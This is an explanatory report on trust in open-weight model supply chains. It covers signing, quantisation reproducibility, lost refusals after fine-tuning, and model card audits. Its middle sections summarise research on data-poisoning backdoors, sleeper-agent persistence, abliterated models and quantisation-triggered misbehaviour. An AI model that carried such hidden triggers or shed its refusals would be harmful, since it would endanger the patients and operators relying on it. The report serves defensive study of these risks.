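The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, coordinates the main tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Google, Nvidia and HiddenLayer, announced version 1.0 in April 2025. In June the group published a common format for the signatures, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signature sits in a separate file, so publishers do not have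 to repackage their models. The format works with any type of model file and with keys from Sigstore, company certificates or other sources.

The weak point for a small user is the signer's identity. To verify a Sigstore signature, the technician has to enter the identity they expect, such as an email address, and the service that confirms it, such as a login provider. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* calls this the "claimed identity". If the technician copies it from an impostor's repository page, the impostor's signature will pass. Open-OSS could have signed every file in its fake, and the check would have correctly confirmed that the files came from whoever controlled Open-OSS. The clinic needs to get the firm's identity from another source, such as a contract or the firm's own website.

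A signature would have been most useful in the breach of July 2026. An intruder on Hugging Face's servers who replaced an honest publisher's files could not have produced a valid signature for the new files without that publisher's key or login. Users who checked the signature would have noticed the change, even though they downloaded the files from the correct page.

### Who signs and who verifies

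Nvidia is the clearest adopter of model signing. According to its *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs all the models it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue. Its NIM software, which runs models, automatically compares downloaded files with their expected checksums, but users have to check the signatures themselves. A checksum can reveal a damaged download, but not tampering by an intruder who can replace both the file and its checksum.

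Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, finds that publishers have begun to sign their models, but the people who run them still have to enforce verification by hand. Automatic checks are available mostly to large organisations. Sigstore's component for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, checks signatures before a model starts, and Red Hat includes it in a commercial product. An administrator still has to label the workloads to check, and the component inspects files only after they have arrived.

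Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe, a popular platform for running models on Kubernetes, verify models when it downloads them. The proposal includes two checks. With hash pinning, the operator enters the hash of an approved version and KServe refuses any other. With signature checking, KServe accepts any version that an approved publisher has signed. Pinning would have blocked Mir2k's poisoned update, but a signature check would have let it through if the user had approved Mir2k as a publisher.

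Hashing a model need not slow its delivery much. In Kliukovkin's measurements, hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass afterward added up to 53%.

None of this helps the clinic, which runs one model on an office computer. Its technician would have to install a command-line tool, Sigstore's *model-signing*, which was still labelled "Alpha" in version 1.1.1 (2025), and the model would need to have been signed. A hub could help such users far more by verifying signatures itself and showing the signer's identity next to the model's name. This is at least plausible, because Nvidia, which has agreed to buy the main hub, Hugging Face, already signs its own catalogue.

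### After the volunteer quantises the model

Suppose that the laboratory and the firm both sign their models. The firm cannot reuse the laboratory's signature, because fine-tuning changes the weights. When the volunteer quantises the firm's model, the firm's signature does not cover the new file either. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that people who run models on their own computers usually have a quantised file, while the signature belongs to the full-precision weights.

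The volunteer could sign the copy. A valid signature would show that the file came from the holder of the volunteer's key and that nobody had changed it since, but not that it was made from the firm's weights. As Liu and Tsai note, a volunteer who had planted a backdoor during quantisation could sign the result just as easily.

An attestation, which is a signed statement about how somebody produced a file, would add some information. The volunteer could state, for instance, that they used a certain version of llama.cpp on weights with a certain hash. But the volunteer can lie in an attestation too, so checking one means repeating the quantisation from the firm's signed weights and comparing the hashes of the two results.

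This kind of check works well for ordinary software. More than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, produce identical files when someone rebuilds them. Quantisation is harder to repeat because the output depends on more than the original weights and the number of bits. The volunteer may have stored some layers at higher precision than others, or used calibration data to work out which weights matter most. Even the compiler that built the quantisation program can affect the result, because small differences in rounding change which values the program stores.

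Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no usable weights file. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment (compiler, processor type and rounding settings) in the file or the model card, and GGUF has no field for it. Nineteen of the cards did name the llama.cpp release the publisher had used.

They then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the information on the cards, they could not reproduce any of the files in a popular 4-bit format. They later worked out two missing details: a rounding setting in the compiler and, for some models, the precision of each layer. With these, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on x86, the processor type in most office computers, and five of eight on ARM processors. They also needed the publisher's calibration results,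 because recomputing them gave different values.

This is a good argument for better model cards. The volunteer could supply the missing details in a few lines and attach the calibration file. Anyone with the firm's weights could test those details, so readers would not have to trust them, and one successful test would be enough for everyone who downloaded the same file. A failed test is harder to interpret, because an honest volunteer may have used an older program or made a mistake in the card. Liu and Tsai found a compiler setting that gave identical results on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but llama.cpp does not use it by default.

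Accepting nearly identical files would not solve the problem. Liu and Tsai could detect random tampering once it affected more than about 0.2% of the weights, but a small, targeted change escaped their statistical test. Even an exact match shows only that the volunteer added nothing, not that the model is safe. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave well until somebody quantises them, and an honest volunteer who did so would produce a harmful model.

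The clinic could avoid the question by downloading the firm's signed weights and quantising them itself, if it has 54 gigabytes of space and someone who knows how to do it. It would be simpler if the firm published and signed its own 4-bit version.

### Signing the model card

An OMS manifest can include the model card along with the weights, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, and leaving out the templates and metadata that people edit later. Attackers can then change how the model behaves without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the paper's attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

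The model card should be in the same signed manifest as the weights. If OpenAI had signed its Privacy Filter card separately, the impostor could have copied the card and its still-valid signature. If one manifest had covered all the files, the copied signature would have failed because the impostor's other files did not match. Even so, this would have protected only people who ran the check or were suspicious of a model with no signature, and few people will be suspicious while most models are unsigned.

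A signed card also gives users evidence of what the publisher claimed. If the firm falsely states in its card that it removed patients' names from the training data, it cannot quietly edit the card later and deny having made the claim. This matters to a company with a reputation and a legal address, but it would matter little to the owner of an account like Mir2k.

Signing model cards is difficult mainly because they change more often than weights. If the firm discovers a flaw and adds a warning, it has to sign a new manifest, but the signature on the old one remains valid. The clinic could download an outdated card without the warning, for example from a mirror site, and the signature would still verify. A signed card therefore needs a version number and a date, and users need a way to check which version is current.

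Maruseac and colleagues plan to let publishers put more information into the signature file, including the model's version, the sources of its training data and the hardware used. Those facts are mostly fixed at release, so they suit a permanent signature. Flaws discovered later would fit better in separate signed notices, which the publisher could issue without replacing the card.

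## What a derivative inherits from its base model

Suppose the laboratory signs its base model together with a model card, and every test result on the card is accurate. The laboratory ran those tests on its own weights. The firm and the volunteer have both since changed the weights, so the clinic has a model the laboratory never tested.

The clinic's copy may have lost safeguards that the laboratory's model had, such as refusing to help somebody plan an overdose. It may also have kept behaviour that somebody planted in the base model and that neither the firm nor the volunteer knows about.

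### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

A laboratory usually builds a chat model in two stages. It first trains the model to predict text in a huge collection that includes plenty of harmful material, then trains it to follow instructions and refuse some of them. The second stage mostly leaves the model's earlier knowledge in place but changes how the model uses it. Later training can change that behavior again.

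Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers with no harmful intent. The share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes later work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples that resemble harmful ones and found that training on those also weakens refusals.

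In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in newer models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, training either all the weights or only an adapter. They then used another model to judge whether the answers to a standard set of harmful requests were unsafe, and measured each model's general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

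| Model | What they trained | Harmful requests answered: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU score: before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | All weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
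| Qwen2.5-7B | Adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

The models that stay useful are more worrying than the broken one in the first row. Qwen2.5 lost less than five MMLU points after training on 100 examples, yet it answered 63.6% of the harmful requests. Llama with an adapter trained on 5,000 examples lost about three points and answered 44.8%. If the firm checked only that its customer-service model still worked, it would see little wrong with either. The first row has the most dramatic numbers but is not the best evidence, because that Llama model scores 28 on MMLU, where guessing among the four options scores about 25. The firm would notice this and would not publish the model.

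Choosing the training data carefully reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Some researchers blame a minority of examples that push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training, so Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 100 examples that conflicted least. When they ranked the examples by one method, the model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Extra safety training beforehand did not protect the model either. One copy of Llama answered none of the harmful requests after training on about 10,000 more refusals, but answered 59.6% after it was then trained on 100 harmless examples.

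Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model can still recognise a harmful request, and that fine-tuning damages a late step that turns recognition into refusal. Their stronger evidence is that ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful. They also copied the internal state of the final layer from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence, because that state almost completely determines the next word.

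The firm could therefore probably repair its model cheaply, as long as it tested refusals. It should run this test even if it used an adapter. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that adapters trained on school mathematics problems substantially weakened the refusals of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than harmful training data did. One test may not be enough. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that a reliable estimate requires several rounds of training and testing, with the different settings that users can choose.

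### Derivatives that people have published

Laboratory experiments show what fine-tuning can do, but their training recipes may be harsher than those publishers use. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared small Llama and Qwen derivatives published on Hugging Face with the official chat versions on 15 public benchmarks. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general ability.

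On harmful requests, the Llama group scored on average 4.9 points out of 100 below the official chat model, while the four Qwen derivatives scored slightly above theirs. The Llama figure overstates the loss because one of the eight models in the average is Llama-3.2-1B before Meta trained it to follow instructions, which is a parent of the chat model rather than a derivative of it. Without that model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

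Individual derivatives also varied widely around the averages. One Llama derivative, from a Russian-language project called Vikhr, scored 6.2 points better than the chat model on harmful requests, although its card has no safety note. Another, Aegis, scored 14.2 points worse, although its card describes training on a content-safety dataset from Nvidia. A Qwen derivative for calling software tools scored 18.5 points better on safety but 29.7 points worse on accepting harmless requests. The clinic would count that as a failure too, because its patients need a help desk that will discuss prescriptions.

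These tests were not very sensitive. One of the Llama derivatives was an "abliterated" model, whose maker had edited the weights to remove refusals, and it scored only 1.9 points lower on harmful requests. In a large related sample, the three judge models all agreed on only about 22% of the answers. A difference of two or three points therefore means little here, and the study does not establish that ordinary fine-tuning is safe. It does show that neither the base model's results nor a safety note on the derivative's card is a good guide to how the derivative will behave.

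Medical models are closer to the clinic's case. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in multi-turn Japanese conversations, compares two medical derivatives with their Qwen3 base models. Both derivatives scored lower than their bases, the smaller at 4.50 against 5.60 and the larger at 4.85 against 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. Three model families (Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe) got worse, while UltraMedical improved consistently. These results give a clinic little reason to assume that a model trained on medicine is safer for patients.

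Han and Takahashi also tested a repair that depends on knowing the base model. They fed the official chat model harmful and harmless prompts and subtracted its average internal state for the harmless ones from its average for the harmful ones. The result is a direction, v, associated with refusing. They then changed certain weight matrices W in each derivative by

ΔW = λ v(vᵀW),

where v has length 1 and λ sets the strength. With λ at 0.2, the part of the matrix's output that points along v grows by 20%, and everything else stays the same. One such patch raised the Llama group's scores on harmful requests by about 8.5 points on average, with no further training. Relying on a single judge instead of three could erase or reverse this gain. The directions for Llama and Qwen were almost unrelated, so a firm that applied the patch for the wrong family could not expect it to work.

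### Safeguards that somebody removes on purpose

A laboratory that releases a model's weights cannot stop people who want an "uncensored" version from removing the refusals, but it can test beforehand how dangerous the result might be. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports such a test, for which OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as harmful as possible and did not release them. Unless otherwise noted, the card's results describe the models' default performance.

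In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI first rewarded a model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to 0% while preserving its performance on other tests. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, with hacking puzzles to solve in a terminal. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and perhaps millions of dollars for computing, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch.

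The resulting models did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, a closed model from the same year. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they did not reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, the level at which OpenAI believes a model could significantly increase severe risks. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11 of them.

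The default model's refusal scores stop applying once somebody retrains it, but the worst-case result still applies if the retrained model's maker has not used better methods or more resources than OpenAI did. That condition becomes less likely to hold over time, because training methods improve and the release cannot be undone. The test concerned help with weapons and cyberattacks, so the clinic cannot use it to judge whether the help desk will give a patient the wrong dose.

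Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that keeping it from users doesn't depend on the model refusing requests. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

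This safeguard should be harder to remove than a refusal, since whoever makes the derivative has to teach the missing skills rather than just unlock existing ones. But the reduction was modest even before anyone tried to reverse it. OpenAI's attempt had even less effect. It roughly halved several biology datasets in the training of gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained on the full data. "We removed this data" describes how the laboratory trained the base model, but it is much weaker as evidence that the model, or anything made from it, lacks the skill.

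### Backdoors that nobody declares

By contrast, the clinic would want fine-tuning to erase a backdoor in the weights. An attacker can plant one without access to the laboratory, because laboratories train models on text from the open web, where the attacker can publish. In this attack, called data poisoning, if enough documents pair a trigger phrase with some behaviour, the model learns to produce that behaviour when the phrase appears. The laboratory may complete its model card honestly and still omit the backdoor, because it doesn't know about it.

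In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger that made a model produce gibberish. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and about 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. For the largest model, that was about 0.00016% of the training text.

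The experiment suggests that larger training sets don't protect against backdoors, at least for models with up to 13 billion weights. People had often assumed they would offer some protection, because they thought an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. The backdoor in the experiment produced gibberish, which is easy to teach and measure. The result does not show that 250 documents would be enough for a subtler backdoor, such as one that gives out a false telephone number when a patient mentions a refill. The attacker also has to get the documents past the laboratory's filters.

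The firm's fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor. In a test described in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that made a model reveal its operator's confidential instructions when the input reached a certain length. They then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, and the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that some backdoors survived even training designed to make a model safe.

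Harmless fine-tuning can ruin a model's refusals without removing a backdoor, even though both seem to survive in part. If each still works 40% of the time, the refusals are a poor safeguard because a user can ask again, but the backdoor is still a serious danger to the clinic.

Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor in the weights. In the MetaBackdoor experiment, the fine-tuned model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model without the backdoor. To discover the backdoor, the clinic's technician would need to hit on the trigger by chance. A poisoned chat template can have the same effect on answers, but somebody can read and replace it, whereas a backdoor in the weights is spread over numbers that people can't interpret.

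In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner for backdoors in open-weight language models. Models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce text from its training, tries fragments of that text as possible triggers, and looks for the unusual internal patterns that a trigger causes. Microsoft cautioned that the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed output. It would presumably also have trouble with a trigger such as the length of the input, because there is no phrase to recover. A clean result therefore gives the clinic some evidence, but much weaker evidence than a clean scan for executable code in a file.

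The third premise of the argument for a standard therefore fails for backdoors the publisher doesn't know about. Publishers can still state where their training data came from and which scans they ran. If someone later discovers poisoned documents in a public dataset, a record of who trained on it would show which models to check.

### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Versions of both failures also occur in the volunteer's step, quantisation, which replaces each weight with the nearest of a small number of permitted values. Four bits allow 16 values. If two neighbouring permitted values are 0.1 and 0.2, weights of 0.16 and 0.19 both become 0.2.

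Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits without malicious intent usually does limited damage. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) found that 4-bit models largely kept the trustworthiness of their originals, while 3-bit models could lose much of it. This is reassuring about the typical case, but the volunteer chose the settings for the clinic's file, and nobody tested it.

The attack mentioned earlier, with weights that behave well until somebody quantises them, works because many different sets of weights round to the same quantised model. Write Q(w) for the result of quantising weights w. An attacker can look for two models, one harmful and one well behaved, such that

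Q(w_good) = Q(w_harmful).

An attacker can publish a full-precision model that behaves well but misbehaves once someone quantises it, because rounding discards the small differences in the weights that made it behave well. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that this was possible with common quantisation methods. In 2025 the same group extended the attack to GGUF formats, where quantised models produced insecure code up to 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision originals.

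Testing the quantised file might expose such a flaw, because the behaviour no longer needs a trigger after quantisation. The laboratory or the firm could make such testing routine by releasing the low-precision version itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI says it carried out the later stages of training with most of the weights already at 4.25 bits each, which lets the larger model run on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Users therefore have much less reason to quantise the model again, and the published tests apply to a file that people can run.

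### What lineage records contain

A user who learns of a flaw in a base model needs to know which other models came from it. Hugging Face displays the `base_model` lines from all the cards as a model tree. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi counted 845 fine-tuned models, 617 adapters, 25 merges and 230 quantised versions in the tree for Llama-3.2-1B.

These figures count only the derivatives whose publishers filled in the line. A search by base model misses the others, so the true number is higher, but we can't tell from the tree by how much. In *The ML Supply Chain in the Era of Software 2.0*, Stalnaker and colleagues (2025) studied the records of 760,460 models on Hugging Face, documented shortcomings in those records, and called for software to check them automatically for inconsistencies.

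The lineage record is less complete for training data. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 models whose tags identified them as derivatives of four small base models. They kept the 1,298 whose cards contained certain words about training or safety, then used a language model to classify those cards. It classified 362 as naming the training dataset, which is 13% of the whole collection. Some of the excluded cards may also have named one, so the true share could be somewhat higher. Still, if someone found that a popular dataset was poisoned, most of these cards would not help anyone find the affected models.

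A record can also list the wrong model from the right family. Laboratories often publish a base model both before and after they train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the two names differ by a word such as "Instruct". A derivative of the earlier version cannot have lost this refusal training, because the earlier version never received it.

This may well have happened in Han and Takahashi's own sample. They measured how far each derivative's weights had moved from the official chat model in one layer, as

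100 × ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖,

the size of the difference relative to the size of the original matrix. Three Llama derivatives had moved by 0.9%, 2.4% and 3.8%. Aegis and a derivative for writing code had both moved by 18.3%. It would be a strange coincidence for two unrelated projects to move the weights by the same large amount. A simpler explanation is that both started from the version before instruction training, and that most of the 18.3% is the difference between Meta's two releases.

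The test results fit this explanation for Aegis. Compared with the chat model, Aegis scored 14.2 points worse on harmful requests, 29.9 worse on cyberattacks and 12.5 worse on general ability. The version before instruction training scored 17.5, 34.5 and 13.5 points worse. Excluding both of these derivatives and the parent, the other five Llama derivatives lost an average of only 0.9 points on harmful requests. If the explanation is right, the safety training described in Aegis's card made a model with few safeguards slightly safer rather than damaging a safe one, and a difference of a few letters in a lineage record would account for most of the apparent damage.

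### Influence without shared weights

A model can also take on behaviour from another model without sharing any of its weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage problem" in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Laboratories use other models to write training examples, rank answers and decide what counts as a good refusal, but rarely disclose this in any standard form. Users therefore cannot tell where a model's refusals or general outlook came from.

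Some publishers disclose both the base model and the source of the training data. The name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B identifies both, since the weights started as a Qwen model from Alibaba and the training examples came from DeepSeek-R1. By January 2026 the model had 608 fine-tuned derivatives of its own, whose publishers may not have repeated this information. Another model in Han and Takahashi's sample, Sushi-Coder, is also based on a Qwen model. Its card lists a training dataset called `claude-4.5-opus-hr-250x`, which suggests that Anthropic's Claude wrote the examples, but the model tree shows only the link to Qwen.

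Other cases are disputed. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The article treats the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattack tests as support for the allegation. This is thin evidence, since a model might be weak at hacking for many reasons, such as a lack of training on it. Outsiders cannot settle such questions from test scores, and a laboratory that had broken another's terms would have a reason not to disclose it.

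The influence can be hard to see even in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference when both models had started from the same base, but generally not when they had started from different ones. Somebody who inspected the firm's dataset line by line could therefore miss a trait that it transmits. Here again it matters exactly which base models were involved, and this is the easiest information for publishers to supply.

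### Tests of undeclared ancestry

When the record is missing or doubtful, the weights can often establish whether one model derives from another. Fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly, as in the three Llama derivatives above, while models trained separately have unrelated weights. For two unrelated matrices of equal size, the measure Han and Takahashi used would be about 141%, because the difference between them is like the longest side of a right-angled triangle whose other two sides are equal. Even 18.3% is therefore clear evidence of common origin. Rounding to 4 bits adds some error, but far too little to hide the relationship, so somebody with the technical skill could check whether the clinic's copy descends from the laboratory's model.

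Someone hiding a model's origin could rearrange its weights so that a direct comparison fails but the model's answers stay the same, so researchers have also looked for tests that use only the answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić et al., 2025) compared how often a suspected derivative and its supposed parent chose the same next word, using unrelated models to establish how much agreement to expect by chance. Among more than 600 models, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. The models had at most 4 billion weights, so the clinic's 27-billion-weight copy is larger than any they tested.

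A hub could compare weights on every upload and fill in or correct the `base_model` line itself. This would work much better than relying on three million publishers to remember. It would do little to detect distillation, though, and comparing the models' answers would not settle the matter either, because similar answers may only mean that both models learned from the same public text. Users still depend on what the publisher chooses to declare about distillation.

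### What still holds for the clinic's copy

Chae and colleagues describe how safety documentation gets separated from a model as people modify and republish it. Reattaching the laboratory's card to the clinic's copy would help, but only for some of the card's contents.

| Claim on the laboratory's card | Does it hold for the clinic's copy? |
|---|---|
| Architecture and number of weights | Yes, and the technician can check it in the file |
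| Sources of the training data, and what the laboratory removed | Yes, as a description of the base model's training; the firm has to add its own data |
| Scores for general ability | Roughly, if the firm fine-tuned gently and the volunteer used 4 bits or more; a short test would confirm it |
| How often the model refuses harmful requests | No; somebody has to measure it again on the quantised file |
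| Worst-case results after hostile fine-tuning | Yes, within the methods and budget the laboratory describes |
| A scan found no backdoor | Only as evidence about the base model; the firm's data or the quantisation could have introduced one |
| The model has a known flaw or backdoor | Assume so until a test of the copy shows otherwise |

The clinic should therefore treat warnings and reassurances differently. If the laboratory warns that its model invents drug interactions, the firm and the volunteer are unlikely to have fixed that by accident, so the clinic risks little by believing the warning. But if the laboratory reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, the clinic could lose a great deal by assuming that the derivative still does.

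The firm is best placed to replace the lost reassurance. It knows the intended use, has the hardware, and could test refusals before and after fine-tuning for very little money. But its results would apply only to its own weights. Somebody would have to repeat at least the refusal tests on the volunteer's 4-bit file and publish the results with that file's hash, so that the clinic could tell which model they describe.

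## What model cards disclose today

Few publishers report test results for a specific file, and many write no model card. The fourth premise of the argument for a standard is that without one, the facts users need are missing or cannot be compared. Researchers have audited the cards on Hugging Face several times since 2022, and their results appear to conflict. The share of models with a card is 43% in one audit and 99.6% in another, and the share that address risk or safety ranges from 2% to 75%.

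Much of the conflict comes from using different standards of disclosure. The easiest standard to meet requires only that a card exist. A harder one requires the card to mention a topic, such as bias, and the hardest requires it to make a claim a reader could check. The warning "This model may give inaccurate medical information" mentions a risk, but the clinic's technician can do little with it. If the card instead states "This file gave a wrong dose in 14 of 200 test questions, which are attached", the technician can check the claim by running the questions again.

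### The first large audits

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on the hub as of 1 October 2022. They found cards in 32,111, or 43% (the paper prints 44.2%, which doesn't match its counts). *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) gives a similar figure of 39.62%.

Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect the sections in each card. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% one on evaluation. Sections on environmental impact were the least common, at 2.0%, and training software had written most of them automatically.

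They also sorted the sentences in some sections by theme. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, contained sentences about results. Publishers may have put scores under other headings, so the true share of cards with results is probably higher. The results were mostly single scores for a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had designed the model card to break results down by group.

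In *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024), two researchers independently read the cards of 389 models instead of searching them for keywords. The models were among the most downloaded of each type in February 2023. The researchers found some information about the training data in 226 cards (58%) and a description of possible bias in 72 (18%). Only 143 of those 226 models also named a dataset in their machine-readable tags, so a count based on tags would have missed more than a third of them. Across all 159,132 models in the study's data, about 14% had such a tag.

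The same group later compared popular models from 2023 and 2024 and found that documentation of training data, bias and licences was still limited after more than a year (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2026, *Datasets, bias, licenses, and terms of use*). A small share of models, all from a few model families, came with terms of use.

### The 500 most downloaded models

The most favourable figures come from Chae and colleagues, who took the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

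| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

An acceptable use policy is a developer's list of forbidden uses. The 21.2% includes only policies that the card or licence mentions, so Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which neither mentions. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so if Alibaba added a link to each card, the share with a policy would almost double, to 40.4%. The policy covers high-risk uses, but a clinic that relied on a Qwen card would not learn that the policy exists. The clinic would see a permissive licence, usually Apache 2.0, and Chae and colleagues doubt that a separate policy can override the broad rights such a licence grants.

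The researchers also searched the cards for words related to twelve kinds of risk, based on a list from the US standards agency NIST. Matches were most common for information security (288 cards), followed by chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (256) and harmful bias (183). Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the words, while Qwen cards contained few. When the researchers mapped the cards by text similarity, those from several large developers formed their own clusters, which suggests that each of these developers has a house style.

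### What the keywords match

The keyword lists may explain why half of the most popular models were counted as having information about chemical or nuclear weapons. The CBRN list includes "capabilit*", where the asterisk stands for any ending, and the information security list includes "capabilities", "availability" and "integrity". A card that contains the sentence "This model has strong multilingual capabilities" therefore counts in both categories. That word may be a large part of why these two categories came first, but the totals do not show how much it contributed.

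Other entries have the same problem. "Radiolog*" matches the card of a model that reads chest X-rays. "Environment*", meant to find environmental impacts, matches instructions for setting up a Python environment. The list for obscene and abusive content includes "synthetic", so it matches any card that mentions synthetic training data. "Bias" is ambiguous because it is also the name for some of the numbers in a neural network.

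The lists can also miss real disclosures because they do not include "safety", "jailbreak", "toxic" or any form of "refuse". If the laboratory wrote "The model refused 183 of 200 jailbreak attempts", the search would miss it, although that sentence is far more useful than a remark about capabilities.

A different keyword search shows how large such errors can be. González, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities*, searched model cards and related text for the names of software engineering tasks. Three words, "debugging", "logging" and "coding", produced almost 90% of the matches, many of them from settings such as `debug: None`. After the researchers removed obvious errors and near-identical cards, 18,117 models remained in their May 2026 data. A language model, which they had tested against human judgements, then read the text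 in context and kept 5,027 of these models, or 28%. The 28% rate does not apply to Chae and colleagues' lists, but it is a good reason not to treat a keyword match as a disclosure.

The figures for cards, licences and use policies do not depend on these words, but the 75.2% for safety-specific fields seems to, and is probably too high. The comparison between developers is also less certain than it looks, because longer cards will contain more of the words by chance. None of this undermines Chae and colleagues' main argument that current cards are inadequate. If anything, the overcounting makes the cards look better than they are. Removing the broadest words and reading a random sample of the matches would give a much better estimate.

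### Topics mentioned without detail

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) came closer to measuring quality. It rated 100 Hugging Face cards on eleven topics, marking each topic as absent, mentioned only, or detailed. A "detailed" entry had to include specifics, such as measurements or something a reader could act on. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% had something on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias and fairness, but these entries were often superficial.

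The cards were chosen to cover a range of models, not at random, so the percentages don't describe the whole hub. The paper reports that some leading laboratories achieve 80% compliance with its proposed framework. That figure comes from software searches of the public web for a separate set of 50 models, some of them closed, so it doesn't measure model cards on the hub.

The study's most useful result for the fourth premise is that the 100 cards used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A person can usually guess that "How to use" and "Getting started" mean the same thing, but a clinic with ten models on its shortlist would have to find and compare the entries by hand.

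Even well-known developers can leave particular risks out of their documentation. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documentation of 14 popular image and video generators, many of them closed. Among those with a model card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections that explicitly discussed child safety and child sexual abuse material. The developers of the others may have safeguards they did not document.

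### Popular models and the whole hub

The 500 models in Chae and colleagues' audit were about 0.02% of the hub. When González and colleagues looked at all 1,533,973 models in March 2025, 31.17% had no card and another 0.31% had an empty one.

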